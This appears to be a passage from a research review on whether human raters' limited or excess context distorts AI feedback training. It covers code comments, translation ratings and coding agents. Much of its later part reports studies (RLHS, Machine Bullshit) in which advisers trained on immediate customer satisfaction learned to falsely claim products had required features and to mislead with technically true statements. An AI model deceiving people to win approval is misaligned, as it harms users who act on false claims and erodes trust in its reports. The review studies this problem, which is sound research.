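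Camerer and colleagues also asked 31 students who had not seen the actual earnings to guess the first group's average from the original reports. Their guesses scattered around the right answer without leaning either way. This supports collecting a judgement while the rater is still uninformed, which is the idea behind naive interpretations. The order matters because people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how much they knew beforehand, an error called hindsight bias. A rater who reads the post first and then tries to recall how the summary would have looked without it has the same problem as the informed students, but is guessing at their own uninformed view instead of the first group's.

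The students' task closely resembles rating in one respect, since both require an informed person to predict the judgement of people who know less. But the students guessed a number, whereas a rater judges a text and can check on the screen whether the comment gives a reason for choosing Z, which may make the rater's task easier. On the other hand, the experimenters told the students exactly whose judgement to predict and paid them for getting it right, while the rater of a code comment may not have been told to think of a maintainer at all. The experiment makes it likely that w is above zero for raters, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how far above.

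### What people outside a conversation miss

The suspicion also assumes that someone outside a conversation understands less. The psychologists Schober and Clark tested this in 1989. One person described abstract figures so that a partner could put them in the right order, and an overhearer, who heard the conversation but took no part in it, tried to do the same. The partners did better, even though the overhearers had listened to the same words.

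Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count this among the results that support a collaborative theory of conversation. On this theory, speaker and partner work out a description together, rather than the speaker simply sending it out for others to decode. The partner may offer a different phrasing or ask for a repeat, the speaker adds detail, and they continue until both think they have understood. An overhearer who gets lost can't ask for clarification. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) says that people in a conversation actively build their understanding together, while overhearers only consume the product.

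Schober and Clark's overhearers heard the discussion, but the person who maintains the code did not see the conversation that produced it, so the gap in understanding could be larger for code comments than it was for the figures. It could also be smaller, because the figures had no ordinary names and the partners had to invent descriptions and agree on them, while programmers can usually refer to a variable by its name. The experiment shows that being outside a conversation can hurt understanding, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in code.

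In Bai and colleagues' arrangement, the rater takes part in the conversation and so is an addressee. Wang and colleagues' raters read a transcript of someone else's conversation, which makes them overhearers, a term that includes people who listen later. They know far more than the maintainer, but they couldn't ask the requester questions either, and they may have misunderstood what the requester meant. Such a rater might be slightly better than the requester at noticing an obscure comment, because some of the conversation is obscure to them too. Schober and Clark measured how well people understood, not how well they predicted another person's confusion, so their result doesn't settle this.

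Together, the two lines of research make it plausible that raters who know the background overlook what a later reader will miss. Informed people overestimate what others know, and outsiders miss things that participants understood. But the two findings come from different people doing different tasks, and no one in either experiment had to choose between two pieces of writing on behalf of a reader who lacked the background.

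### When raters see too little

An experiment in translation research did vary what raters saw while they chose between two texts. In that field, raters usually had less context than readers, because researchers had them judge single sentences in random order, while people read translated news as whole articles. Using such ratings, a team at Microsoft had reported in 2018 that its machine translations of Chinese news into English were as good as a professional's.

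Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations. Each rater judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Half of the raters saw the Chinese original and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning, while the other half saw only the English and chose the better English. The table shows how often raters chose the human translation and how often they chose the machine translation, excluding ties.

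| What raters saw | Chose human translation | Chose machine translation | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Chinese and English, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| English only, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| English only, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

Raters who had the Chinese original and judged single sentences showed no statistically significant preference, which matches the claim of equal quality. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation. Counting ties in the total, the share of judgements favouring the machine fell from 50% for sentences to 37% for articles among raters who had the original, and from 32% to 22% among those who didn't.

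For example, in a six-sentence article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to object to the name in it, but someone who reads the whole article may think it is about three apps.

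Rating single sentences therefore created a context mismatch. A reward model trained on the single-sentence choices of the raters who had the original would learn a score difference of about 0.2 in the machine's favour, which is roughly nothing given the sampling error, whereas one trained on the same raters' choices between articles would learn a difference of about 0.3 in the human translator's favour. The raters were translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience, and more care wouldn't have fixed the mismatch, because nobody can notice that a name is inconsistent after seeing it once.

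The study was small, with four raters in each half, and agreement between raters was low. Läubli and colleagues also had to discard the single-sentence judgements of four raters who had seen the same sentences within whole articles, because seeing the articles might have influenced them. But the preference moved in the same direction in both halves, and the researchers could identify the kind of error responsible, so the finding deserves more confidence than the numbers alone would justify.

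The table also shows that raters who had the Chinese original were more lenient towards the machine than raters who had only the English, which is all that most readers of a translation have. Perhaps knowing what a sentence was supposed to mean made its clumsy wording easier to accept. The comparison can't establish this, because the two groups were different people answering different questions. Läubli and colleagues suggest instead that most of the raters with the original were native speakers of Chinese, to whom a literal translation may have seemed more natural than it would to an English reader. In that case, the raters' background would still have hidden a fault, but through their native language rather than their knowledge of the original text.

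Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, instead varied how much of a chat raters saw. They took 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and had crowd workers judge one of the recommender's replies in each after seeing none, some or all of the earlier conversation. The workers judged whether a recommended film was relevant to the request and, separately, how useful the reply was. When judging usefulness, the workers also saw what the film-seeker wrote next.

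Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation gave more favourable ratings, which Siro and colleagues attribute to a lack of evidence against the reply. For example, if the film-seeker's last message was "anything similar?", a worker who didn't know what it referred to could only assume that the recommender had understood. Relevance labels made with no history matched those made with the full history 61% of the time. Usefulness labels, which had three levels instead of two, matched only 15% of the time.

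The researchers' measure was how well workers agreed with one another, and more history did not always improve it. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For relevance, kappa rose from 0.53 with no history to 0.70 with all of it. For usefulness, it rose from 0.64 with none to 0.68 with some, then fell to 0.56 with all. The full history could contain conflicting evidence. For example, a recommender might repeat a film that had already come up, and the film-seeker might then say they would watch it. Workers who knew about the repetition could reasonably disagree about whether the reply was useful.

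Workers agreed most when the only history they saw was the first message in which the film-seeker said what they wanted, with a kappa of 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. With summaries of the conversation written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the figures were 0.60 and 0.63. But workers can also agree because they have all overlooked the same thing, and Siro and colleagues acknowledge that the label workers agreed on after seeing the first message may not always have been the most accurate. They had no ratings from the film-seekers, so they could show that the amount of history changes the labels but not which amount produces the right ones.

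## Does this explain the comments and descriptions that AI models write in code?

Rater error may partly explain these comments and descriptions, but no published experiment appears to isolate the cause. The hypothesis is that raters who read code inside the conversation like comments that explain the code or the edit to the requester, and that training on their choices makes such comments more common. Studies of code offer only indirect evidence on whether raters have this preference and whether it depends on the conversation.

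The hypothesis covers two kinds of comment. A restating comment repeats in English what the next line does, such as "add 1 to the counter". A narrating comment describes an edit, such as "X now set to Z as requested". Narrating comments are the clearer case of context mismatch because they refer to a conversation that the later reader hasn't seen. Restating comments make sense without the conversation, but they may still help a requester who is learning to program and waste an experienced maintainer's time.

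### What a maintainer needs

Programmers can usually explain a change in code comments or in the description of a pull request, a proposal to add the change to a shared codebase. Another programmer normally reviews the proposal before someone merges (accepts) it. In Microsoft's *The comments that go into code* (2026), Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, advises programmers to use the description to persuade the reviewer that the change is right at that moment. Comments are for information that stays useful after the review.

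Chen gives examples from real reviews. One programmer wrote that they had checked every call to a function and found only one that passed the wrong flag. That belongs in the description, because someone may add another faulty call the next day. A link to the documentation of the data format that a function accepts belongs in the code, because anyone who uses the function will need it. Chen also warns against comments that make sense only to someone who has read the description. For example, a programmer might write a replacement for an old function and put this above it: "When all clients have migrated to the new function, keep this." Without the description, a maintainer would read the comment as an instruction to wait for something to happen and then do nothing.

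Under *Code comments*, the software company GitLab's guidance for its own codebase, programmers should explain why the code is as it is and assume that the next reader "has no context and limited time to understand it". Comments may be up to three lines long. Longer explanations go in the description of the change, which a maintainer can look up from the line of code.

By these standards, the fact that X changed from Y to Z belongs in the description. The code needs a comment only if the reason for Z isn't obvious, for example because an outside service rejects any larger value. A maintainer who can look up the description also has more context than we have assumed so far in this example, provided that someone copied the reason into it from the conversation.

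### Do programmers prefer commented code?

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare about 3,000 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem, and in 765 pairs they differed in how heavily they were commented. For these pairs, the researchers took sparsely commented code from existing datasets, had a language model write a heavily commented version, and checked the result by hand. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), based on which program they would choose in their daily work.

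In one pair, both versions compute Fibonacci numbers. The heavily commented version includes "Base case: if n is 1, return 0" above the lines that do this. Two of the three experts preferred the sparsely commented version, and the third strongly preferred the heavily commented one.

Such disagreement was typical. When two programs differed in commenting, two experts' ratings of the pair differed by 1.93 points on average, compared with 1.81 for modularity, 1.67 for computational complexity and 1.49 for readability. Two people choosing at random among the six possible ratings would differ by 1.94 points on average. The experts' average difference on commenting rules out near-unanimous support for either style, although as many as four in five ratings could still have favored the same one.

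The experts hadn't requested the code in a conversation and didn't have to fix or extend it later, so their ratings can't show how either situation changes preferences. The study also covers comments that restate the code much better than comments that narrate an edit, because the programs were complete solutions with no earlier edit to describe. But it does make the hypothesis more plausible, because if programmers are this divided about comments when they read code on its own, a small influence from the conversation could decide which version wins most comparisons.

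Some programmers want comments to explain how the code works even when there is no conversation. Dhakal, Su and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement*, showed ten programmers a series of Java methods (short units of code), each with two comments. The programmers picked the better comment, rewrote it and gave their reasons. Some wanted more detail about the method's logic, which is close to asking for a restatement of the code. Others wanted to know why the method existed, or preferred the more concise comment. A rater could therefore favour comments that restate the code just because the code is unfamiliar. We can't tell from the survey whether those programmers would have preferred no comment, since both options had one.

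In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence to ratings made inside the conversation. They collected about 500 choices that users made on the spot in each of three settings: accepting a suggested completion, asking for code in a chat, and asking for an edit to highlighted code. They then had 13 AI judges choose between the same outputs. To find out what drove the choices, they listed qualities, had a language model score each pair on them, and estimated how much weight the users and the judges gave each one.

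In edits, the setting most like the example of X and Z, users gave more weight than judges to "explicitness and clarity", a quality that includes detailed documentation. In one case, a user chose the edit with more comments and an AI judge chose the one with fewer. This fits the hypothesis, but the same quality also covers clear variable names, so the result can't be attributed to comments alone. The users were also working in their own files, and some may have been thinking about maintaining the code themselves. In chat, however, judges favoured longer explanations of code and users favoured shorter ones, so people who have just made a request don't always want more explanation.

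### Do automated judges favour comments?

If reward models pass raters' preference for comments into training, they should score commented code higher. Mittal and colleagues tested two reward models as judges, which predicted users' choices between edits only 47% and 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Both are small public models, so they are a poor guide to the ones leading companies use.

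AI judges might also encourage comments independently of human raters, since developers use AI judgements in training too. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested whether AI judges changed their verdict on a program after superficial changes that left its behaviour the same. All the judges were susceptible, in all five programming languages. In one example, a judge correctly rejected a faulty program but accepted it after the researchers added a cue suggesting authority. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes similar tests of comments. One makes the comments around a program more assertive, for instance by claiming that it "definitely handles edge cases". Another concerns the risk that a judge will mistake longer comments for more rigorous work.

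Reward models have learned other superficial preferences, such as one for length, so a preference for comments would be unsurprising. A researcher could easily test for it directly by adding the comment "X now set to Z as requested" to one of two identical pieces of code, giving the reward model each version with the conversation, and comparing the scores. This would show whether the reward model favours comments that narrate a change, but not why.

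### What agents' pull requests show

Coding agents are AI systems that edit a codebase and open pull requests themselves. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests that people and five of these agents made to real projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The median share of added lines that were comments was 7.6% for Claude Code, 6.5% for GitHub Copilot, 4.2% for Cursor, and zero for OpenAI Codex, Devin and people.

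These figures are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. The models behind these agents have presumably all had some preference training, yet at the median, two of the five agents commented no more than people did. The agents also ran on different models, under different instructions and on different tasks, so the hypothesis could still be true of some of them. Kraishan counted comment lines without classifying them, so a comment that gives an important reason counts the same as one that describes an edit.

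Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written code with similar human-written code from the same projects and found rather small differences in the code itself. But they identified the AI-written code by searching for comments that credited an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". This excluded files without comments, so the sample is poor evidence of how often AI models write comments.

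*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examines how people responded to pull requests from the same five agents. The table combines that paper's merge rates with Kraishan's figures for comments and for reverts, which are merged changes that someone later undid.

| Author | Comment share of added lines (median) | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
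| Claude Code | 7.6% | 59% | 10.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 6.5% | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 4.2% | 65% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0% | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 0% | 54% | 14.5% |
| People | 0% | – | 11.5% |

Neither outcome varies consistently with the amount of commenting. Codex and Devin both had a median of zero, yet Codex had the fewest reverts and Devin the most. The comparison covers only five agents, and differences in the work they did could easily hide a real effect of comments.

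A merge is also weak evidence that a later reader will find the change clear. Half of the completed Codex pull requests reached their final state within about a minute. Someone who merges a change that quickly has probably already seen it, perhaps because they asked for it, so they are closer to a requester than to a maintainer. Watanabe and colleagues found that reviewers responded faster to agents whose descriptions had more headings and lists, but they caution that those agents may have made simpler changes.

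Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, suggest that reviewers may be too easily satisfied. In one project, agents' new functions resembled existing ones more closely than people's did (an average similarity score of 0.29 against 0.15), which suggests that agents often rewrote code they could have reused. Yet across a larger set of projects, reviewers expressed less anger and disgust in comments on agents' work than on people's. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to write code that looks helpful, but they did not test this. The comments may also have been milder because reviewers see less point in getting angry at a program.

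According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 17% of human reviewers' comments on agents' code were about understanding it, compared with 31% on human-written code. Perhaps the agents had already explained more. But reviewers have the description in front of them and read the code soon after the change, so explanations that satisfy them may still not be enough for a later maintainer.

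In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents wrote better messages than people for individual commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request, but summarised whole pull requests slightly less well. They scored each commit message by its similarity to one that a language model wrote from the changed lines alone. A message that only restates the change can score well this way, while one that gives a reason not visible in the code may score lower. The agents may therefore have done better on commits because they tend to restate the code, the same habit that makes their code comments unhelpful.

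### How Anthropic changed its instructions

Companies can discourage unwanted comments without knowing what causes them. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company used to tell its coding agent, Claude Code, to "default to writing no comments" and to keep any comment to one short line. In July 2026 it announced that it had replaced this rule for its newer models with an instruction to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

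Anthropic says older models often wrote incorrect comments, so it accepted a rule that was too strict for some users and some complicated code. It says newer models have better judgement. For those models, it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

This is good evidence that Anthropic no longer thinks its models need a near-ban on comments. But the models still have an instruction about comments, and Anthropic gives no counts, so it doesn't show that they would stop narrating their edits without that instruction. An evaluation that only checks whether programs work would not detect a puzzling comment. An agent could also match a file's comment density and still fill its own comments with messages to the requester.

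The change is weak evidence about the cause. Newer models may comment better because raters had different instructions, because the training data changed, or because the models are better at working out what a file needs. The incorrect comments that Anthropic mentions also fit the hypothesis poorly, since a rater who has read the conversation has good reason to mark them down. Context mismatch would more naturally explain comments that are accurate but useless to a maintainer.

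### Other explanations

Models may have learned the habit from code that people wrote. Before any preference training, a model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, including programming lessons. Thorry (2026), in a forum post, blames tutorials, which comment on obvious steps so that beginners can follow. The blog post *Repetitive comments* (2024) blames programmers more generally for writing so many such comments. Both are opinions without measurements, but the explanation is plausible for restating comments. It seems weaker for narrating comments, which a tutorial has little reason to contain. But people who answer questions on programming forums often post corrected code with a comment marking the fix, and a model could have learned to write narrating comments from those answers.

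The problem could also come from written demonstrations. Developers often train a model on example answers before they collect comparisons, and the people who write these examples may also picture the requester as the reader. The context would then still cause the problem, but through the writers' choices instead of the raters'. No published study seems to have tested this for code comments.

The best-tested alternative explanation is that comments help the model write the code. A language model writes code one piece at a time and can use its earlier comments when it writes the next line. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing comments written by stronger models at the start of weaker models' answers to programming problems. When the comments came from a correct solution, the weaker models' success rate rose by 17.2 percentage points on average.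 Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. Making one step of a correct comment wrong removed the benefit.

They also told 14 models to write no comments at all. Four solved significantly fewer problems, and the worst affected, Gemma-4-E4B-IT, fell from 54% to 39%. If developers reward such a model for code that passes tests, training could preserve or strengthen its commenting even if no rater sees the comments. But comments are not necessary for good performance. Two models each solved about 81% of the problems, although comments made up 0.1% of one model's output and 71.4% of the other's.

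This explanation fits comments that plan the code before it is written. It fits a comment like "X now set to Z as requested" less well, because that comment reports a finished edit. Writing it just above the line might still remind the model which value to use, though. Most of the experiments also used self-contained competition problems, where no one had complained about an earlier version.

These causes can work together. In the earlier worked example, pretraining or demonstrations might explain why 5% of outputs had a narrating comment before preference training, and raters' choices might explain the rise to 89%. Finding such comments in a model's output before preference training would therefore not rule out raters' choices as a cause.

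### An experiment that would separate them

The first part of the experiment would test people. Researchers would prepare four versions of the same edits: one with no comment, one with a comment that restates the code, one with a comment that narrates the change, and one with a comment that gives the reason for it. They would randomly assign programmers to compare the versions either after reading the conversation or after seeing only the resulting code and being told they will have to maintain it. Another group would change the code, so that the researchers could measure time and mistakes as well as opinions. RealHumanEval compared programmers' preferences with the work they completed, but it did not pass the code on to a later reader.

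Suppose the raters behave as in the worked example, so that 62% of those who read the conversation choose the narrating comment and 38% of those who don't read it do. About 65 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a difference of 6 percentage points with the same probability would take about 1,100 in each group. The comparison would also give an estimate of how much the conversation adds to a comment's score, which ordinary preference data can't provide.

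The second part would test training. Starting from the same model, researchers would train one reward model on the choices of people who had read the conversation and another on the choices of people who hadn't. They would then train a policy against each and count the comments. Counting comments after every earlier stage of training would help with the other explanations, which make different predictions:

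| Explanation | When the comments should become more common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge as the requester | Training on preferences | Choices by people who see only the code |
| Models copy tutorials and forum answers | Pretraining | Removing such code from the training text |
| Models copy written demonstrations | Training on demonstrations | Demonstrations written for a maintainer |
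| Comments help the model write code | Training that rewards working code | A separate place for the model to plan |

If both policies narrated their edits equally often, the conversation would be an unlikely cause. If only the policy trained on the first group's choices did so, that would be the first direct evidence for the hypothesis.

### When the later reader is another AI agent

A later maintainer of the code may now be an AI agent, and comments don't always help AI agents. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), one model trained on commented code produced the exact correct fix for 9.8% of bugs when the code it was given included comments, and for 2.8% when it didn't. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026), adding AI-written comments changed models' success at translating programs between languages by between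 −90% and +435%. *Inside Out* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with similarly mixed results. In one, incorrect comments did substantial harm while missing comments had little effect, and in another, most models understood long code better without comments.

AI agents may need reasons as much as people do. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) studies the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents, which tend to grow because nobody knows which instructions are safe to delete. When an AI maintainer could see comments explaining why each instruction was there, the files it produced led to compliance 6.7 percentage points higher than the projects' actual rewrites did. Although these were instruction files rather than programs, an agent deciding whether it may change a piece of code faces a similar choice.

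A narrating comment could mislead an agent more than a person. A programmer who reads "X now set to Z as requested" will probably ignore the comment and look for the reason elsewhere, but an agent might treat the old request as an instruction that still applies and fail to change X when it should.

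## Do ratings given at the end of a conversation predict how useful the output proves?

Ratings given at the end of a conversation can predict usefulness well if the rater can already check the output, but they can fail badly if its value depends on something the rater will only find out later. In the code example, the comment satisfied the requester but puzzled someone else. A requester who follows a chatbot's advice lives with the result themselves, but rates the advice before knowing how it turns out. The strongest evidence comes from *RLHS*, where AI advisers learned to please customers who then bought the wrong thing.

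### An adviser that customers can't check

The researchers simulated a shop that sells ten kinds of product. A customer chooses among three models of one product and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The shop's chatbot has a table of each model's price and eight features, with some entries unspecified. The customer can't see the features, and in some versions can't see the prices either, so they have to ask the chatbot.

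The researchers scored the result with a simple measure of utility:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys a product without the required feature scores −1.
- A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid.

In one scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K. Television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Television B costs $1,010, but the chatbot's table doesn't give its resolution. If B lacks 8K, the customer scores 1 for buying C, 0.77 for buying A and −1 for buying B. A chatbot trained on customers' immediate preferences recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

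### Foresight and hindsight

When the conversation ends, the customer doesn't know whether the television will turn out to have 8K, so their rating depends partly on a prediction. Let s stand for the facts about the products and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. Let EU(s, z) be the utility that a customer in state z can expect if the facts are s. *RLHS* then defines two values:

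foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

In the first formula, b is the customer's belief about the facts. In the second, P is the belief of a simulator, a language model that generates what happens after the purchase, and w is the information it is given. If the researchers leave the adviser's reply out of w, the reply still affects what the customer buys, since z appears in both formulas, but it can't affect how good the purchase looks in hindsight.

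Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. If the adviser admits this, the customer leaves with a utility of 0. If the adviser claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer buys it and ends up with a utility of −1. But when the conversation ends, a customer who is 95% sure of the claim expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. They will therefore rate the false claim above the honest answer, and training on such ratings will make false claims more common.

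Suppose a simulator shows the customer what happened after the purchase, but wrongly reports that the television has 8K in 20% of cases. The false claim is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. This is higher than it should be but still below 0, so the honest answer scores better. With or without the simulator, the false claim is worth 2p − 1, where p is either the probability the customer assigns to 8K or the rate at which the simulator reports it. A persuasive adviser can raise the customer's p but not the simulator's. An imperfect simulator can therefore still help, although one that wrongly reported 8K more than half the time would also reward the false claim.

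In training, the procedure has three steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the adviser and decides what to buy.
2. The simulator generates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K.
3. An evaluator who has both the conversation and the outcome compares two such visits and picks the more satisfactory one.

In most of the experiments the customer learned only about the product they had bought, which the researchers call partial hindsight, so their feedback couldn't penalise an adviser for leaving out a better alternative. In one scenario a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Two models had such racks, one at $950 and one at $770. The adviser trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and would never have found out about the cheaper model.

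The evaluator also has to see enough of what follows the output. The researchers prove a bound for an evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model and sees the next N steps before choosing. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at any step can vary by at most R, the evaluator misjudges the difference between two outputs by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only error from consequences that come too late for the evaluator to see, and holds only if the consequences they do see are real. For the code comment, the simulation would have to run until somebody needs to change X, perhaps a year later.

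### What the advisers learned

The researchers trained two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was used as both the customers and the simulator, and it supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers then tested the advisers on 1,200 new scenarios.

When the comparisons reflected immediate satisfaction, ratings rose during training while utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With partial hindsight, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average utility was higher, at 0.18.

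DPO, which skips the reward model, did less damage. Utility was −0.51 with immediate comparisons and again 0.18 with hindsight. The customers had the same blind spot under both methods, so the difference is probably due to how strongly each method optimized for high ratings.

The experiments also support the argument about imperfect simulators. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, it was less accurate than the larger model, but reinforcement learning still brought utility to 0.12. The researchers found the same broad pattern when they replaced the shop with restaurant recommendations and online course advice.

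Training a model to please shoppers also seems to have made it slightly worse at recognising falsehoods in tasks outside the training. On HaluEval, a test that includes spotting made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate comparisons from the shop, and 58% after training with hindsight.

### What human customers thought

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate comparisons and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used one version and ten used the other.

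Participants saw three products with hidden features and received a requirement to satisfy. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature or the price, and it replied with answers it had generated in advance. They bought a product or left, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated their satisfaction again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this decision to measure regret.

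| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate comparisons | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two advisers' first ratings, given at the end of the conversation, differ by 0.05, which is well within sampling error. A developer who relied on these ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the advisers, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

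Among people who used the adviser trained with hindsight, those who gave higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant relation for the other adviser. This suggests that ratings stop being informative once a developer trains a model to raise them, though confirming it would take a third group of people using an untrained model.

### How far the result carries

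The human study is good evidence that an adviser can earn decent ratings while giving bad advice, but several features of it made the gap between ratings and quality easy to find. The value of a purchase depended mostly on one fact, which the customer couldn't check beforehand and learned for certain afterwards. With most advice, people never learn so clearly whether it was good. Participants also learned the outcome within minutes, since half of them finished the whole study in under five. They didn't spend their own money or use the television afterwards. The study therefore tested how ratings change when people get new information, which may differ from how they change after months of use.

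The prepared answers may have made the participants easier to fool, because they couldn't ask the chatbot whether it was sure or where it found the resolution, as a suspicious shopper might. Both advisers were also small models, much less capable than today's. A more capable model might be more honest, or better at finding claims that customers believe.

The training used no human raters, so whether the harm it caused would also occur with them depends on whether Llama-3.1-70B judges as people do. The researchers checked this with ten training scenarios. In each, 30 people visited two shops and said which they preferred, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. The model's decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. These results are reassuring, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%, and the majority vote doesn't show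 how much individual raters disagree.

In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues rewrote the 1,200 test scenarios to examine what the advisers had learned to do. In the new versions, the cheapest product either had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 67.9% afterwards. When the table had no entry, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

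The trained model often claimed that a product had a feature even when it assigned this a low probability in a multiple-choice question, so its claims didn't simply reflect confusion about the products. Liang and colleagues also counted paltering, in which a statement is literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering was associated with a drop in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards.

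These results show how the advisers misled their customers, but they are not an independent replication because they come from largely the same research group and the same trained models. They also suggest that the effect is weaker outside the shop. The four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured rose by 27% to 58% in the shop, but by only 8% to 10% in a new test with 100 other kinds of AI assistant.

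### Programmers who preferred the slower model

Earlier studies had already found that people's approval of a model could diverge from their results with it, even though nobody had trained the models on those ratings. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, and the rest had one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how long each task took, how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and how helpful they rated the model afterwards.

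The table shows the three model families that the researchers tested in both forms. Programmers working alone took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time per task compared with working alone | Typed suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
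| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

Programmers liked CodeLlama-34b least on all three measures, although they worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. In the chat window they were about 23% faster. A developer who chose between the two models by approval would have picked CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time.

The programmers had reasons to dislike CodeLlama-34b. It took about ten seconds to answer in the chat, twice as long as the others, and more than half of the people who commented on its typed suggestions complained that it lacked context. Programmers notice these problems at once, but a saving of one minute per task is hard to notice without a clock, so their ratings may have measured how pleasant the model was to use.

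Keeping a suggestion was a better measure than accepting it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which agrees with the task completion times. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so keeping it for even a minute reflects a more considered judgement.

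The evidence for a reversal is limited because it concerns one pair of models, which did not differ significantly in accepted suggestions or copied code. GPT-3.5 was the best liked of the three models and the fastest, so approval had some predictive value. Most participants were students working on problems that take minutes, and no model helped them finish significantly more tasks.

### Users and outsiders

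People who have used a model for a task may judge it differently from people who only see the result. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) presents HALIE, a method for comparing the two judgments, and tries it on five tasks with four models, three of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

In one task, users corrected AI-written summaries of news articles. They rated the model TextDavinci most helpful, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.4 for the smaller TextBabbage. They also changed fewer words in TextDavinci's summaries, about 12 per summary against 16. But outsiders who assessed the uncorrected summaries judged 89% of TextBabbage's to be consistent with the article, and only 65% of TextDavinci's.

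TextBabbage had copied much longer passages from the articles, which makes a summary accurate but not necessarily a good starting point. Ziegler and colleagues' raters had also rewarded copying. An outsider with a checklist sees the accuracy but not how much work a user still has to do to turn the text into a finished summary. But the outsiders and the users both had the article in front of them, so neither group can stand in for a later reader who has only the summary.

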